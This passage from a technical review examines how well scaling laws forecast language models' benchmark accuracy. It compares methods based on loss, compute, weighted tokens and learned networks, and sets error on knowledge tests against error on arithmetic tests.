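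accuracy = a × e^(c × loss) + b

Accuracy on such a task forms a straight line that is easy to extend when plotted against e^(c × loss). Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) followed this pattern. On the others, accuracy got worse as loss fell, changed direction, was too scattered, showed no trend, or jumped.

The 39% figure is the share of tasks that follow a straight line, not the share that can be forecast. A task whose accuracy jumps and then levels off counts as a failure here, although a sigmoid might fit it once the jump has begun. With 46 tasks, the standard error is about 7 points, and a different choice of tasks could move the figure further. The re-examination firmly establishes that a smooth average can hide many irregular tasks, since both findings come from the same models.

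Lourie, Hu and Cho also showed that the choice of validation text, the text used to measure loss, can reverse a comparison between models. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, the RedPajama models did better at equal loss on C4 text, but the C4 models did better at equal loss on computer code. On HellaSwag, the two sets of models did about equally well at equal loss on C4 text, but the C4 models did much better at equal loss on code.

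A likely reason is that RedPajama contains code and C4 has hardly any. A model trained on C4 needs much more training to reach a given loss on code, and by then it has also learned more about everything else. If so, the reversal comes from comparing models by their loss on code, and doesn't show that either collection is better overall.

Changing the task or the setup altered trends as well. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre's results with another team's on ten tasks that both had used, and described three that behaved differently:

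- CommonsenseQA changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean trend in the other team's. Gadre's version offered fewer answer choices.
- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the other team's results, because those models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal it.
- MMLU improved in both, but the curves differed in shape and in how much they scattered.

The BoolQ case is a reason to distrust small studies more than forecasting, because a wider range of models revealed the trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho describe downstream scaling laws as unreliable under current practice, but expect that better technique might fix some of the problems.

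### Conditions for a reliable forecast

Krajewski and colleagues, working at Apple, replied that accuracy can be forecast directly from compute, with no intermediate loss. Their formula is:

−ln(accuracy) = A/C^α

In the formula, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each task. For multiple-choice tests, accuracy is first rescaled so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1. The formula was fitted to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations, then tested on held-out models that used up to 6.7 times as many. The average error over twelve tests was 2.0 points.

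All the models behind this result were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, with the same mix of web text, code and mathematics. The curve was fitted only to results at least 5 points above chance. For another set of models trained on C4 alone, the formula still fitted eight of the tests, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

GPT-3's published scores show why the condition about chance matters. Fitting the formula to the smallest and sixth-smallest GPT-3 models gives these predictions for the largest:

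| Test | 125 million parameters | 6.7 billion | Predicted for 175 billion | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.0% | 51.6% | 81% | 71.2% |
| Three-digit addition | 0.15% | 0.90% | 2.7% | 80.4% |

Under the 5-point rule, a forecaster would have forecast accuracy on TriviaQA but not on addition, because none of the six smaller models reached 1% on addition. Declining would have been right, but it leaves open the more interesting question of how well larger models would add. The TriviaQA forecast is 10 points too high, perhaps because the GPT-3 models don't have a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters.

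Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a second formula that doesn't assume a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. It has separate terms for parameters (N) and tokens (D): −ln(accuracy) = A/N^α + B/D^β. Its average error on held-out models was 1.8 points. These included the models trained with the most compute and those with the most tokens per parameter (160).

They also argue that the two-step method is worse because errors from the two steps compound. In their comparison, its predictions were off by 4.4 to 4.7 points on average, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula. Those averages match the results for just five multiple-choice tests (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag), so they don't show which method is better for trivia or word problems.

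Bhagia and colleagues found the reverse. When they predicted accuracy in a single step from parameters and tokens, the average error was more than 30 points. The two teams used different formulas and extrapolated over very different distances. The Apple models were at most 6.7 times beyond the fitted range, while the targets in the ladder study used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model. A direct formula may work well only over short distances, but nobody has run both methods over both distances with the same models.

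Poorly tuned small models can make even forecasts of loss unreliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, varying how many training settings, such as learning rates, they tried at each size. With 4 settings per size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a scaling law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it predicted the loss of larger models accurately. Estimates from separate samples of 128 runs per size agreed close to the data but diverged further from it, because they gave different values for the lowest loss that any model could reach.

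Gadre's study found that averaging over tasks makes forecasts steadier, but a forecast of the average can be accurate even when the forecasts for single tasks are wrong. If the forecast is 5 points too high for trivia and 5 points too low for arithmetic, the average is exactly right, but anyone interested in arithmetic still has a forecast that is off by 5 points.

### Weighting the tokens that matter

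Instead of averaging the loss over all tokens equally, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, learned a weight for each token in a small validation set of 550 examples. The method works as follows:

1. A small language model reads the text and gives each token a weight.
2. For each of more than 50 open models, the weighted losses add up to a capability score.
3. A sigmoid, with its floor at chance level, converts the score to accuracy on one benchmark.
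4. The method adjusts the weights to reduce the error in predicted accuracy, refits the sigmoid, and repeats.

For a benchmark of hard reasoning tasks, the tokens with the largest weights were ones that a reader could predict only by following the steps, such as which ball a player holds after several swaps.

Ge and colleagues fitted the weights on smaller models and tested them on larger ones, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B. The table gives the typical error in points, which is the square root of their published mean squared error.

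| Benchmark | Weighted tokens | All tokens equally | Right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH, hard reasoning tasks | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |

Weighting helped a lot except on HellaSwag, where the plain average did slightly better. The comparison is difficult because the models come from several developers and were trained on different text. The difference in training text also explains why loss on the right answers predicted accuracy so poorly here after working well for Bhagia and colleagues, whose models were all trained on the same dataset.

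An error of 7.9 points is still too large for many purposes. Four of the test models scored between 80.0% and 92.4% on GSM8K, so errors of that size could easily put them in the wrong order. The method also needs the benchmark scores of dozens of existing models to learn its weights, so it cannot be used for a new benchmark.

### Learning from earlier training runs

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced fixed formulas with a neural network called NeuNeu, trained on 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. NeuNeu uses a run's accuracy so far, the compute between measurements, and the probabilities the model being trained gives to 256,000 individual tokens of validation text to predict a range of likely accuracies later in the run.

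In the tests, NeuNeu predicted the rest of a run from its first 20%. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points, 44% lower than the 3.56 points for logistic curves that map average loss to accuracy. The logistic curves had the advantage of using the true future loss, but they didn't use the run's accuracy so far, which turned out to matter most.

| Test, average error in points | Always predicting the average | Logistic curve | Network without token losses | NeuNeu |
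|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

Hu and colleagues attribute about 90% of the improvement to the flexible network and the record of past accuracy, and only about 10% to the token losses. Their result therefore modestly supports the idea that averaging the loss throws away useful information. A version given the average loss did no better than one given no loss.

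The 66 tasks are also less varied than they sound. The number matches MMLU's 57 subjects plus nine other tests, and weighting the published errors that way reproduces both overall averages. MMLU therefore largely determines the 44% figure. On MMLU, the logistic curves are a weak baseline, since they barely beat always predicting the average score from earlier runs.

NeuNeu predicted better than any of the alternatives on runs unlike those it had learned from: Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model that isn't a pure transformer. The logistic curves' errors on these runs were about four times as large as on familiar ones. NeuNeu also kept its accuracy on 13 tasks that Hu and colleagues had withheld from its training. Its 80% ranges were close to correct, containing the true score 77.6% of the time, and few other published forecasts include a tested margin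 of error.

Another method, from *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), measures how well a model predicts solutions written by experts or stronger models. At each token, it records measures such as whether the expert's token was among the model's five most probable, and it gives more weight to rare tokens or to points where the model's prediction was uncertain. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the next correct step.

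Curves fitted to the first 80,000 steps of one OLMo-3-7B training run predicted accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training, with an average error of 2.4 points over ten multiple-choice tests. The average error was 5.9 points for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute.

The errors behind that average varied widely between tasks. The new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten. Its forecast for ARC-Easy was off by 4.9 points, while the forecast from loss was off by 0.1. On OpenBookQA it was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exactly right. The forecasts were tested on a single run, with one final score per task, so some of the near-perfect ones must be luck.

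NeuNeu and this forecast both predict the final accuracy of a training run already under way, so neither result shows that anyone could predict a much larger model's accuracy before training it.

### Are forecasts worse for arithmetic than for knowledge?

None of these studies compares knowledge with arithmetic directly, but two publish errors for both. The table gives errors in points. The formula with one bend, an alternative that Krajewski and colleagues tried, lets the trend change slope once. WebQS is a set of short factual questions.

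| Forecast | Knowledge | Arithmetic or multi-step |
|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues, power law | TriviaQA 2.6, WebQS 1.7 | GSM8K 5.6 |
| Krajewski and colleagues, one bend | TriviaQA 4.2, WebQS 0.3 | GSM8K 8.1 |
| Ge and colleagues, weighted tokens | MMLU 3.8 | BBH 4.8, GSM8K 7.9 |
| Ge and colleagues, all tokens equally | MMLU 15.5 | BBH 24.1, GSM8K 27.3 |

GSM8K has the largest error in every row, usually about twice the error on the knowledge tests. MMLU is only partly a knowledge test, so TriviaQA is the better comparison.

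Much of the gap may come from the wider spread of scores on GSM8K. Models in Ge's study scored from about 17% to 92% on GSM8K and from about 45% to 84% on MMLU. With weighted tokens, the typical error is about a tenth of the range on both tests. Relative errors in the Apple study are also closer together, at 6.2% for TriviaQA, 7.3% for WebQS and 9.7% for GSM8K. Forecasts for word problems miss by more percentage points, but there is little evidence that word problems are inherently less predictable.

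Patel and colleagues' other results show the same pattern as the table. They ranked 18 reasoning models on tests held out from the ranking method. The predicted order agreed better with the true order on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two broad tests of academic subjects (a rank correlation of 0.88 on each), than on the AIME and HMMT mathematics competitions (0.73 on each). Ranking the models by ordinary loss on web text gave correlations of 0.52 and 0.54 on the academic tests and 0.37 and 0.25 on the competitions. Some of the gap between the academic tests and the competitions may again be noise, because AIME has only 30 problems a year.

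Plain addition is almost absent from this literature. Of the studies here, only Ye and colleagues' includes short sums, and their network predicted those well because its training data included other models whose accuracy had already jumped. The forecast errors for GSM8K come from models that could already solve many of the problems, so we can't infer from them how far off a forecast would be if all the smaller models were still failing.

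### What a forecaster can rely on

Forecasters can reasonably extend a trend on trivia and multiple-choice knowledge tests to a model with several times the compute, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way, provided the training text stays similar. At a hundred times the compute, the ladder forecasts were still good for MMLU and HellaSwag but missed ARC-Challenge accuracy by a sixth of its true value, so the margin should depend on how accurate earlier forecasts for the same test were.

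For arithmetic, none of these formulas is useful until scores are clearly above zero. Zero scores from small models are not evidence that a larger model will fail, as GPT-3's addition scores show. Counting correct digits or measuring the probability of a worked solution can reveal progress earlier, but nobody has shown that these measures predict the model size at which whole answers start to be correct.

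Predicting which of two training runs will score higher is often easier than predicting the scores themselves. Patel and colleagues used 4-million-parameter models to rank 25 sets of training text by how well 1-billion-parameter models trained on them would do, and ordered more than 85% of the pairs correctly. NeuNeu picked the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for logistic curves. Such predictions can help a developer decide which run to continue even when the predicted scores are several points off.

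Forecasts for the next generation of commercial models have much weaker support, because developers change the training text and the training method along with the size. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only base models and warn that later training can change accuracy. A forecast based on size or compute could be far off, as VibeThinker-3B's scores in competition mathematics show. A reader can judge such a forecast by checking whether its method has predicted the accuracy of larger models that weren't used to fit it, and whether it beats guessing the average.
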